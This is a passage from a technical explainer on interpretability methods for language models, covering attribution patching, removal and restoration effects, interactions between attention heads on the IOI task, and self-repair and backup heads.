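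This formula estimates the effect of patching a whole component. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the idea to connections and called the method *edge attribution patching* (EAP). EAP still multiplies the change in the sender's output by a slope, but it takes the slope with respect to the receiver's input. EAP scores every connection this way and keeps those with the largest scores as the circuit.

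In the invented system, the estimate for a single component is exact. With everything on, the slope for A is 6 − 4 + 2 = 4, which equals the loss from patching A's whole output because the score is linear in each switch when the others stay fixed. Real models are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong. On IOI, Nanda found that attribution patching closely matched patching for the outputs of individual heads and most layers, but not for the first MLP block or the whole residual stream. This is partly because normalization removes any change in the stream's overall size, so the slope in the stream's own direction is zero, however large the replacement.

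Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects on a task where a small model completes a Python function's documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and overstated them by a factor of about two. EAP still recovered hand-built circuits well, which suggests that it can identify important connections without measuring their effects accurately. Nanda recommends using the estimates to generate hypotheses, then checking the leading candidates with real patching. Checking an overrated component wastes a little time, but an important component that the estimates underrate may never be checked.

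### When the slope is flat

Attribution patching underestimates a component's effect most severely when the slope is flat at the starting point but steep further along. This often happens with attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first scores 6 points higher and gets 99.75% of the attention. If the contrast prompt reverses the gap, the first position's share falls to 0.25%. But because the curve is almost flat at the start, attribution patching estimates a fall of only about 3 percentage points.

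Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. To fix this, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the slope only for the computation after them. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

They also found misses where the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The invented system has a mild version of this, since A's direct path adds 8 points and its path through B removes 4. If the path through B removed 7.9, A's total effect would be only 0.1, and a small error in either estimate could hide it. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the slopes through one layer at a time set to zero, then average the absolute values of the results. This greatly improved the estimates for three of the worst misses among MLP neurons.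 Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict, but the third had no direct effect.

Hanna and colleagues address flat slopes by measuring them at several points. Their method, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), blends the numerical encodings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the slopes:

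estimated change = (z′ − z) · average of ∂m/∂v over the blends

Here z and z′ are the sender's outputs and v is the receiver's input. If the curve is steep anywhere between the prompts, the slopes at some of the blends should reflect that. The researchers found that five blends were enough, so the method remains fast. It also works with measures of behavior for which plain EAP fails, such as how far the output probabilities have moved from their normal values. This distance is zero, its lowest possible value, in the unaltered model, so its slope there is zero for every connection.

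EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with true patching effects on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small, and plain EAP's correlation was always lower. On a task about matching verbs to subjects, plain EAP gave too low a score to the essential connection from the input to the first MLP block, and its circuits failed until they included about 1,000 connections. But EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer in size to the true effects, and on IOI both methods produced clearly worse circuits than actual patching did.

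Averaging also changes what the score measures. In the invented system, B's slope is 0 when everything is on and 4 when everything is off. If we move all four switches together from off to on and average the slopes, A gets 5 points, B 2, C 2 and D 1. B gets credit even though patching it alone in the original run has no effect. An average over blended prompts reflects how the model behaves between the two prompts, so even an exactly computed average can differ from the patching effect.

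### When attention hides its own inputs

Kramár and colleagues judge an estimate by how well it matches patching. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) argues that patching itself can miss important parts of attention. Attention weights must sum to 1, so lowering one position's score shifts weight to the others. If those positions hold similar information, the output barely changes.

In their example, a head gives two positions half its attention each and a third position none. The first two have the value 1 and the third has 0, so the head outputs 1. Ablating the score of either of the first two moves all the weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Only ablating both scores brings it to 0. Patching one score at a time would make both seem unimportant, and would also underestimate any earlier component that helped produce those scores.

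The slope is zero as well. For a position j with attention weight s, it equals

s × (g − ḡ)

where g measures how much that position's value helps the answer and ḡ is the average over all positions, weighted by attention. If every position that gets attention helps equally, g equals ḡ and the slope vanishes.

Edin and colleagues' method, *gradient interaction modifications* (GIM), runs the model normally but changes the backward pass in three ways:

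- It recalculates attention as if the weights were spread more evenly. Positions with different values then enter the average, and the terms no longer cancel.
- It treats the normalization factors as constants, so that rescaling can't hide a component's effect.
- It halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as a query and a key, so that they share the credit.

The researchers confirmed in several models that ablating the two largest attention scores together often has a larger effect than their separate effects would suggest. In Llama 3.2 1B, GIM identified important components better than the other slope-based methods in early layers, but integrated gradients did slightly better in later ones. The researchers could not show that GIM's gains come from correcting the underestimated joint effect, because spreading out the attention also affects the backward pass in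 other ways. In one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, spreading out the attention sometimes made the results worse.

GIM also depends on a view about which components deserve credit. Edin and colleagues compare the two positions to two members of a firing squad who shoot at the same moment. Each is responsible, although either shot alone would have been enough. They would give no credit to a component that starts contributing only after another is removed. On this view, B's zero in the table of direct effects is correct, and the 2 points it gets from averaging slopes are a mistake. But an auditor who wants to know whether removing A would stop the behavior still needs to know about B.

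### Narrowing the search first

Another way to save time is to run path patching on fewer heads. *Accelerated Path Patching* (APP; Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) selects those heads with pruning methods, which are normally used to shrink models. It first ranks heads with a quick pruning score based on the size of their weights and activity. A second ranking uses the difference between a head's activity on the original and contrast prompts, which favors heads that respond to the task. APP keeps the heads that do well on either ranking, because some necessary heads behave the same way on both prompts. It then runs an automated form of path patching on this reduced set.

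Across five tasks and four models, pruning removed 56% of the heads on average, and the full method used about 60–93% less computation than ordinary path patching. Pruning could not fully replace path patching, because circuits found by pruning alone had to be larger to perform equally well.

The faster method lost some accuracy. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary path patching found 21 heads that together restored 97% of the logit difference. The faster method found 19 heads, 18 of them the same, but they restored only 82%. In GPT-2 large, it found fewer than half of the 193 heads found by the full search, and the restored share fell from 93% to 68%. Andersen and colleagues describe the circuits as similar overall, which is fair for some tasks and models but not for IOI. The method also can't recover a head once pruning has removed it, so it may discard a partial contributor with low activity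 before measuring its effect.

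## Necessity, sufficiency and interaction

A component's direct effect measures what it contributes to a target while the components in between stay frozen. It doesn't show whether the component is necessary for the behavior or sufficient to restore it. Researchers test necessity and sufficiency by patching the component's whole output and letting the change affect later components.

The *removal effect* measures necessity. It is how much of the behavior disappears when only one component's output is replaced with its output from the contrast prompt, a procedure called "noising". The *restoration effect* measures sufficiency. It is how much of the behavior returns when only one component's original output is restored in a run on the contrast prompt, which is called "denoising".

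Write Y(p, q) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p while the component has the output it would have on prompt q. With o for the original prompt and c for the contrast prompt:

removal effect = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c)

restoration effect = Y(c, o) − Y(c, c)

Heimersheim and Nanda call it an underrated point that a component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it, or sufficient without being necessary.

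### Both effects in the four-component system

When everything is on, the score is 10. Turning off only A lowers it to 6, with 4 points from B and 2 from C. Turning off only B changes nothing, and turning off only C or only D lowers the score by 2 points. When everything is off, turning on A alone raises the score to 6, B alone to 4 and C alone to 2, while turning on D alone has no effect.

| Component | Removal effect | Restoration effect | Removal minus restoration |
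|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Neither column adds up to 10. The removal effects omit 4 points because B can replace that part of A's contribution. Turning off A alone therefore loses 4 points fewer than A supplies, and turning off B alone loses nothing. The removal effects also include 2 points twice, because removing either A or D eliminates the term 2ad. Their sum is therefore 10 − 4 + 2 = 8.

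The restoration effects have the opposite errors. They include 4 points that B supplies only when A is off and miss the 2 points that need both A and D, so they sum to 10 + 4 − 2 = 12. A researcher who kept only components with a removal effect would discard B, and one who kept only components with a restoration effect would discard D.

Restoring a single component can also repair a behavior that depends on several. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the contrast prompt, removing the head, the neuron or the encoding of either word breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's saved output already reflects what it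 received from the head and the two words. Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace".

A late component can therefore be sufficient in this sense even if it depends entirely on earlier ones. When researchers restore name mover 9.9, they also restore the effect of the S-inhibition heads that steer it.

### Defining the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues relate the two effects through a third quantity:

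removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(o, c) − Y(c, o) + Y(c, c)

Measuring the interaction takes four runs of the model: one unaltered run on each prompt, and one run on each prompt with the component's output replaced by its output on the other prompt. The interaction is how much more the component contributes when the rest of the model processes the original prompt than when it processes the contrast prompt. The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any model.

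The last column of the table gives the interactions in the invented system. D's is +2 because D works only with A present, and B's is −4 because A makes it redundant. A's interaction of −2 is the sum of −4 from B and +2 from D. A component's total interaction can therefore be small or zero even when it has large interactions of opposite sign with different partners.

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect by the intermediate steps it passes through. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. They argue that researchers have treated removal effects as measuring only what passes through one component, when they also include the interaction.

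The total difference between the two prompts is also the sum of the restoration effect, the effect of everything that bypasses the component, and the interaction. For A this is 6 + 6 − 2 = 10, where the second 6 is the score with B, C and D on and A off. The interaction can also account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect on the disease alone, so both separate effects are zero although the treatment works.

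### Why transformers produce interactions

The residual stream lets information bypass any single component in a transformer, because it also carries the outputs of other components. Patching a head doesn't change the outputs of earlier layers or of other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive the sum of all these outputs, and if they process it nonlinearly, the head's effect depends on what else the stream contains.

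Suppose a later step squares whatever it receives, and the head and its bypass each supply 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. The output is 4 with both, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

interaction = δ_M · H · δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in its bypass, and H is the average curvature of the later computation across the region between the four runs. The squaring step has a curvature of 2, so the product is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

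The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the effects of the two changes add, as they do when the later computation is linear. The effects add in most of the artificial transformers that researchers compile from hand-written programs. In trained models, closely matched prompts limit the interaction by keeping both changes small. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied six IOI heads with different roles, gradually moving each head's patched output from its original value to its contrast value, and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

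### How far the two rankings disagree

They next ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the contrast prompt only changes one word between singular and plural. It was 0.603 on a gender bias task and 0.513 on a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt.

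On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the contrast prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On the year task, it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

On IOI, even the most important heads rank differently by restoration effect and removal effect. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has the largest restoration effect but ranks 12th by removal effect. S-inhibition head 8.6 has the largest removal effect but ranks 133rd of 144 by restoration effect. A rank correlation alone would not show this, because it gives every head equal weight and a low value could come from differences in rank among the many heads that hardly matter.

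These are some of the values behind the rankings, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names in the contrast prompt. A negative removal effect means that patching the head raises the logit difference.

| Head | Class | Restoration | Interaction | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
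| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 |

The three name movers have the largest restoration effects in the model, but their interactions cancel much or all of these effects. Removing head 9.6 improves performance. It ranks 142nd by removal effect, just above the two negative name movers, and a researcher who used only that ranking would mistake it for a head that works against the right answer. The name movers' function is the easiest in the circuit to describe, yet only one of the three ranks in the top ten by removal effect.

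The previous token, duplicate token and induction heads have the opposite profile. Removing one hurts the model's performance, but restoring one alone has almost no effect. All nine are among the top 26 heads by removal effect, while only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by restoration effect, at rank 19. Most S-inhibition heads have somewhat larger restoration effects, up to 0.254, but they too contribute mainly through the interaction.

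Much of this is due to the contrast prompt, which contains three unrelated names instead of "Mary" and "John". A restored S-inhibition head can still direct the name movers to a position, but they will copy whatever other name is there. Restoring a name mover works because its saved output already contains "Mary".

Using a more similar contrast prompt removes most of the disagreement between removal and restoration, but it doesn't make the rankings more complete. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of replacing them, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by removal effect. Agreement between the two methods may therefore only mean that the prompts were too similar to reveal some heads that contribute to the behavior.

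The restoration effect also varies widely across prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of its average.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They follow *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015), which makes the same case for medicine. In one of its simplified examples, acid reflux inflames the esophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues, because otherwise the inflammation heals. In another, heavy radiation damages the gonads and causes infertility even after the exposure ends. Both causes work through an intermediate injury, but stopping the cause after the injury would help only in the reflux case. A doctor would want to know which case applies, and can learn this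 from the size of the interaction.

### Pairs of heads

A head's interaction is a single number for its relationship with the whole rest of the model. The helpers and head 10.7 all have positive interactions, although the helpers support the right answer and 10.7 opposes it. To separate such cases, researchers can ablate heads in pairs and measure the *cross-interaction*:

cross-interaction = loss from ablating both − sum of the losses from ablating each alone

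A positive value means that each head matters more once the other is gone. In the invented system, turning off A and B together removes 8 points, compared with 4 + 0 separately, so their cross-interaction is +4. Turning off A and D together removes 4, compared with 4 + 2, so theirs is −2. These signs are the reverse of those for the single-component interaction because the cross-interaction starts from the intact model and removes a partner, whereas the single-component interaction starts from the contrast prompt and adds everything else.

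Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine helpers. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as expected if the helpers act by providing input to the S-inhibition heads. The strongest was −0.503, between 8.6 and 5.5. By contrast, all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive cross-interactions. With 8.6 ablated, the two negative name movers did only about half as much harm, probably because they also depend on the S-inhibition heads to locate the name they push down.

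The effect of removing head 10.7 also depends on the name movers. When researchers ablate all three, removing 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 0.27 instead of raising it by 1.249. This fits the copy suppression rule, because 10.7 has less to suppress when the name movers stop predicting the name.

The drop in suppression may also explain why removing a name mover seems to have so little effect. Erramilli found that ablating the name movers and the negative name movers together had an effect that differed by 1.830 from the sum of their separate effects. In every condition tested, this interaction was larger than the one between the name movers and their backups. The drop in suppression may therefore hide more of the name movers' importance on IOI than the backups do.

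Pairwise tests can also change how other circuits are described. In the task with years, earlier researchers described the first few MLP blocks in GPT-2 small mainly as a chain in which each block relies on those before it. In a pure chain, every cross-interaction should be negative, because ablating one block removes part of what the next one uses. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating block 1 alone reduced the score by 0.374, ablating block 2 alone by 0.517, and ablating both by 1.107. The joint loss is 0.216 more than the sum, so the interaction is positive and the two blocks partly compensate for each other.

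### When removing more heads costs less

With more than two components, the joint loss is the sum of the removal effects plus a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and every larger group. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit give about 67 million terms. Researchers can avoid listing them by treating a set of heads as one component.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues did this with the circuit and the 118 heads outside it:

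| Heads ablated | Loss of logit difference |
|---|---|
| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two sets of heads contributed independently, ablating all the heads would lower the logit difference by 6.19. The actual drop is 3.68, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. The outside heads help the model while the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08, which means they were pushing the model toward the wrong name. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone did, so a few extreme cases can't account for the result.

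The figure for all 144 heads is also the whole difference between the prompts. Only attention heads move information between positions, and both prompts in a pair end in the same word, so replacing every head's output leaves the final position exactly as it would be on the contrast prompt. Little in that prompt favors either name. Ablating the circuit alone lowers the logit difference more than replacing every head does, so the circuit's removal effect would be 129% of the behavior.

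Removing a set of components can also give a different estimate of its importance than restoring it. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports five cases in which a search found a circuit by restoring its parts, and the researcher then set the same parts to zero in a run on the original prompt. The fraction of the behavior that the circuit restored differed from the fraction lost without it by 0.224 to 0.852. Interaction could explain these differences, but so could the replacement values, since restoration used values from a matched prompt and removal used zeros.

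Searches with different aims can find different circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which introduces search methods that account for interactions, notes that a set of heads may support a behavior while backups elsewhere preserve it when those heads are removed. Removing another set may stop the behavior only because many tasks rely on it. Several of the methods the paper compares against found heads whose removal strongly disrupted the target task, but these methods scored below zero on a measure of how specific the damage was to that task.

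### Whether interacting causes have shares

Geneticists met the same difficulty when they tried to divide a trait between genes and environment. Lewontin (2006; first published 1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of a particular outcome each one produced. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure what each man contributed. In the same way, nobody can split a person's height into a part from genes and a part from the environment.

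Some causes do contribute separate shares of an effect. In a 1988 essay (reprinted as Sober (2010), *Apportioning causal responsibility*), the philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Each force follows its own law, and the particle's total acceleration is the sum of the accelerations the two forces produce.

In the invented system, C resembles one of these forces. It adds 2 points whatever the other components do, and its direct, removal and restoration effects are all 2. A and D resemble the bricks and mortar, because the 2 points from the term 2ad require both, and dividing them equally would only be a convention. A and B are different, because either can supply 4 of the points without the other.

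On a strict reading of Lewontin's argument, only C can be given a share of the credit, because A's contribution depends on B and D. A milder reading would also credit A with the 2 points it adds in every combination. Either way, at least 6 of the 10 points can't be credited to a single component, because either A or B could supply 4 of them, and A and D supply the other 2 together.

Lewontin also criticized the usual workaround, which is to divide up the variation in a population instead of an individual outcome, because the answer then depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in that population. He warned that causes that interact little within a narrow range of conditions may interact strongly over a wider range, so we can't assume that they add up in general. The IOI results support his warning. Swapping two names makes the removal and restoration rankings nearly agree,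 but using unrelated names reveals large interactions among the same heads.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replied that the strength of a cause is well defined if we specify what would replace the cause and what the background conditions are. The strength is then the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with the replacement.

Northcott imagines a corn plant of an expensive strain that grows to 145 cm with the best of three fertilizers. The plant's environment is responsible for all 145 cm when compared with one in which nothing grows, and its genes are also responsible for all 145 cm when compared with having no working genes. Northcott calculates the joint effect of genes and environment separately, and it is also 145 cm, not the 290 cm that adding the two effects would give. With more ordinary alternatives, choosing the best fertilizer over the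 average of the other two adds 45 cm, while choosing the expensive strain over the average of the other two strains adds 7.5 cm.

Removal and restoration effects both meet Northcott's standard. Both compare the same output with the same alternative, and they differ only in whether the rest of the model runs on the original prompt or the contrast prompt. A's values of 4 and 6 are therefore both correct, but they measure its effect under different prompts.

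Northcott's account also covers the direct effect of 8, using an example from Sober. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot made all the difference if we suppose that Watson stays still, and none if he shoots. Removing A's contribution while holding B silent is like keeping Watson still, and gives 8. Letting B respond gives 4. Northcott finds it natural to keep Watson still, but admits that many philosophers would let him shoot.

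Northcott's reply justifies the individual measurements, but they still aren't shares of a total. His two figures of 145 cm don't divide up the plant's height, just as the removal effects of A, B, C and D don't divide up the score. Lewontin's objection still applies to anyone who wants credits that add up to the whole without first choosing a rule for splitting the interactions.

The right background depends on what a researcher plans to do. Northcott's farmer, who has a fixed budget, has to compare the particular seeds and fertilizers for sale. An auditor who wants to know whether disabling a head will stop a behavior needs the removal effect, with the other components free to respond. A researcher looking for a place in the model that carries the answer needs the restoration effect. For head 9.9, the restoration effect is 70% of the 3.68 difference between the prompts, and the removal effect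 is 8% of it. A claim that the head accounts for some percentage of IOI is therefore incomplete without the background.

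## Backup components and self-repair

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the break but made no difference to whether the bottle ended up broken. Philosophers call this *preemption*. A removal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the cause, so by this measure Suzy's throw gets no credit.

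*Slaying the Hydra* applies the example to IOI. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, partly because the eight backup name movers took over much of the copying. Four of the backups closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses and therefore copies the second "John".

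Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They did not know whether self-repair happened outside the IOI task.

### How common and how complete self-repair is

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used prompts that called for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer, then how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. Ablation also disrupts anything that depends on the layer, so they expected the logit to fall by at least the direct effect. For most layers and prompts,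 it fell by less.

To find out why, they ablated one attention layer and remeasured the direct effects of all the later layers. When they ablated layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The later layers usually made up for only part of the lost contribution.

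MLP blocks also compensated, but in a different way. Many normally lower the top answer's score, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was removed. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 points and later MLP blocks cancel 2 of them. Removing the layer also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by 3 points instead of 5, even though no other component has taken over the layer's function.

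Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define the amount of repair as follows:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the invented system, turning off A removes 8 points of direct effect but lowers the score by only 4, so the self-repair is 4.

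Rushing and Nanda tested models from several families, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. When a head was ablated, the rest of the model might restore almost none of its effect on one token and more than all of it on another, which improved the prediction. They therefore reject any general rule that a fixed share of a late head's effect, such as 70%, is restored.

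Some of this repair doesn't involve another head or MLP block. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization step scales up what remains. If S is the step's divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda froze everything after the head except the normalization, and estimated that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to small sets of MLP neurons that cancel less after the ablation, and these neurons differed between prompts.

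The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, normalization amplified the remaining logits on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was an average, and on all of them when it was zero. For another head in that layer, replacing its output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

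Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal grows and shrinks with the previous layer's output. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair even though no backup had taken over. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the results on IOI.

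### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers who want to find true backups need to separate them from these other kinds of compensation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this by looking for components whose effect grows after a particular set of components is gone. On IOI, their method (CoAx) works as follows:

1. Choose the main components, here the three name movers.
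2. Run the intact model and save its logits.
3. Ablate every other head, one at a time, and record how the logits change.
4. Ablate the three name movers together and save the new logits.
5. With the name movers still ablated, ablate every other head one at a time and record how the logits change from those in step 4.
6. Subtract the size of each head's change in step 3 from the size of its change in step 5, and rank the heads by the result.

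The size of a change is the average squared change in the logits, weighted by each token's original probability, after subtracting any shift that all tokens share. This measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer.

Applying the same steps to the invented system, with A as the main component and the score in place of the logits, gives:

| Component | Points lost with A on | Points lost with A off | Growth (difference of squares) |
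|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | −4 |

B ranks first because it matters only when A is off. C contributes equally whether A is on or off, and D stops contributing when A is off. The subtraction is needed because a ranking based only on contributions with A off would also give C a positive score.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. Their proof uses a model with this output:

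output = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here w is a contribution to the logits, q is 1 while the main components work and 0 after their removal, and b is the backup's activity, which is 1 unless someone ablates it. Another component, n, is also active but doesn't appear in the formula. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating either b or n changes nothing and the slope with respect to each is zero. Any score based on a component's activity, slope and separate ablation must therefore be the same for b and n. Once q is 0, b supplies all of w, while n still supplies nothing.

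The proof covers only backups that have no effect in the intact model, and only those three kinds of measurement. Real backups can be detected in other ways. Gong and colleagues identified most of the IOI backups in the intact model by checking which heads tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers, or which heads attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence. But these checks require researchers to already know the name movers or their function.

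On IOI, CoAx ranked the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5. The best standard score from the intact model, a version of attribution patching designed to handle canceling effects, reached 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758. Ranking them by the difference between their attribution scores with and without the name movers gave 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states.

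The researchers also checked whether disabling other, similar heads would reveal the same backups. They tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in layer, harm to the task and overall effect on the output. Using these sets as the main components gave an average AUC of about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

An AUC of 0.941 doesn't mean that the top of the list consists of backups. Only four of the documented eight are in the top eight, and about six are in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may also compensate for the name movers, because the eight documented heads account for only part of the repair. Gong and colleagues added up the direct contributions of three groups of heads to the logit difference:

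| Heads | Before removing the name movers | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so about half the compensation came from heads outside the documented group. Some of that gain probably came from weaker suppression by the negative name movers. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

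The researchers tested whether the top-ranked heads carry out the repair by removing the name movers and holding the top eight heads at their original outputs, so that those heads could not respond to the removal. Holding them lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

Adding the top eight to a circuit without backups also brought it closer to the model. The incompleteness score, here the gap between the circuit's and the whole model's responses to losing the name movers, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit with the documented backups scored 0.30. However, choosing the heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered the gap further, to 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the right heads.

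The evidence from other behaviors is weaker. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by CoAx and by how much freezing each one reduced the repair, using different prompts for the two measurements. The rankings agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but their average correlation was only 0.12. Researchers must also know which components to remove before the method can find their backups.

### Witness pinning

Gong and colleagues froze the backups to see how much of the repair would disappear. *Slaying the Hydra* uses the same operation to measure the main component's importance and calls it *witness pinning*, after a term from the philosophy of causation. A witness is a component downstream of the one being removed, and pinning it means holding it at its output from the starting prompt. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw makes a difference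 again.

Write Y(p, q, r) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p, the component has its output from prompt q, and the witnesses have theirs from prompt r. With o for the original prompt and c for the contrast prompt:

pinned removal effect = Y(o, o, o) − Y(o, c, o)

In the invented system, B writes nothing while A is on, so pinning B keeps its output at zero when A is turned off. Turning off A then lowers the score from 10 to 2, so A's removal effect is 8 instead of 4.

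In a real model, researchers rarely know which components to pin, so *Slaying the Hydra* averages over many random choices. On IOI, pinning raises the name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers the backups' score from 0.74 to 0.60, which puts the name movers above the backups, as expected.

Pinning can also hide real contributions. D affects the score only through A, so if researchers pin A at its original 8 points, removing D has no effect. The same would happen to an S-inhibition head if they pinned the name movers it steers. Pinning everything downstream of a component leaves only its direct effect, the part that doesn't pass through other components. To choose what to pin, researchers therefore need some idea of which components compensate for a removal and which pass on the removed component's influence.

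*Slaying the Hydra* also used pinning while training a method that searches for circuits. Pinning every eligible head made the resulting circuits worse on all three of the paper's measures for GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. The tests don't pin the remaining heads, so those heads can compensate when others are removed. A search that prevents compensation may therefore select heads whose removal matters less in the test.

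### Whether the IOI backups are backups

The backups' score of 0.74 without pinning is surprising because these heads supposedly do little until the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured a smaller effect. But they also found that ablating the eight backups in the intact model lowers the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as ablating the three name movers (0.28), so the backups as a group contribute even when the name movers are present.

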